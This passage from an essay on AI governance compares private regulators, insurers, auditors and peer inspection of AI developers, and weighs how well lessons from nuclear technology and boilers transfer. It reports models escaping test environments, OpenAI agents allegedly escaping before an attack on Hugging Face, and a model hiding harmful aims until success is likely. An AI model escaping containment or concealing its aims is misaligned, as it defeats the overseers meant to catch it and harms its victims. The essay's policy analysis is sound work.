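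The main danger is that the companies would control the body. The stockbrokers' authority has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas an AI body might get a twelfth of its budget from a company it had to punish. Thomas replies that the public can watch a dozen companies more easily than thousands, and that the companies already influence policy through private lobbying. Both points are reasonable, but they make a strong supervising agency essential.

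Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete for developers' business. The government would set the required results, such as an acceptably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and developers would have to hire a licensed regulator that could achieve them. Elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept, and the regulators would have a reason to invent better ways of testing.

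Weil objects that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies faced pressure to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued securities chose who rated them. Grenfell's certifiers had the same conflict of interest. A government could cancel the licences of lenient regulators, but recognising them would require much of the expertise it was trying to obtain from the private sector.

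The objection is strongest for rare disasters. A government can count car crashes to see which regulators are too lenient, but it can't do that for catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Connecticut is starting a trial of up to five licensed verifiers, whose certificates will help a developer in court but won't fully protect it. A few years without a disaster would not show that the verifiers had been strict enough.

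Weil would have insurers do the checking, because they lose money when they approve something dangerous. He notes that Underwriters Laboratories built its reputation while fire insurers backed it. He also cites the car insurers' crash-test institute, which rates how well cars avoid pedestrians. That example is weaker than it looks, because the braking pledge the institute helped negotiate left pedestrians out. Weil agrees that a financial stake is not enough without adequate capital and rules that leave the developer with part of each loss.

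Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors that would also help under the other schemes. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. But an audit doesn't stop anything by itself, so someone with power over the developer, such as an insurer or a regulator, has to act on the findings.

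In a body modelled on INPO, engineers from one developer would inspect another. They would know what to look for, so companies couldn't dismiss them as outsiders. But developers guard their training methods closely, and an inspector from a competitor could learn valuable secrets. Developers could more easily copy INPO's system of shared warnings, because all of them need to know how a model escaped from a test environment. CSIS proposes a government database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's, which could serve some of the same purpose.

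INPO also operated alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant. The Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, but these controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners and are a poor substitute for a safety inspectorate.

### How far the history applies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and develops less predictably. Hatz argues that differences can be instructive too, because it is useful to know when a policy that worked for nuclear technology would probably fail for AI. Differences between AI and boilers or bridges can be instructive for the same reason.

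The comparison with AI could fail because earlier engineers learned from accidents that were terrible but limited. Boilers exploded often enough to give inspectors plenty of wreckage to study, and no single explosion could destroy a country. Boiler design also changed slowly enough that a lesson from one decade was still useful in the next. AI developers release new models every few months, and what they learn from one may not apply to its successor.

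Developers have repeated, limited failures to learn from. Weil argues that the weak safeguards and poor containment behind the Hugging Face attack could also lead to the worst disasters. If so, fixing the causes of small incidents should also reduce the risk of large ones. This argument is persuasive for models that misbehave openly, but much less so for a model that hides harmful aims until it is likely to succeed, because such a model might cause no small accidents first.

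AI developers also have advantages that boilermakers lacked. Lap-joint boilers stayed in use long after engineers knew they were dangerous, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer within hours. It can also repeat a test thousands of times and search its records of what the model did, as Anthropic has done. A boiler inspector had to work from fragments of the boiler and survivors' memories.

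Records help only if someone reads them in time. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that it learned of the attack from the victim days later. Rapid updates are also risky because a faulty one can reach every customer at once.
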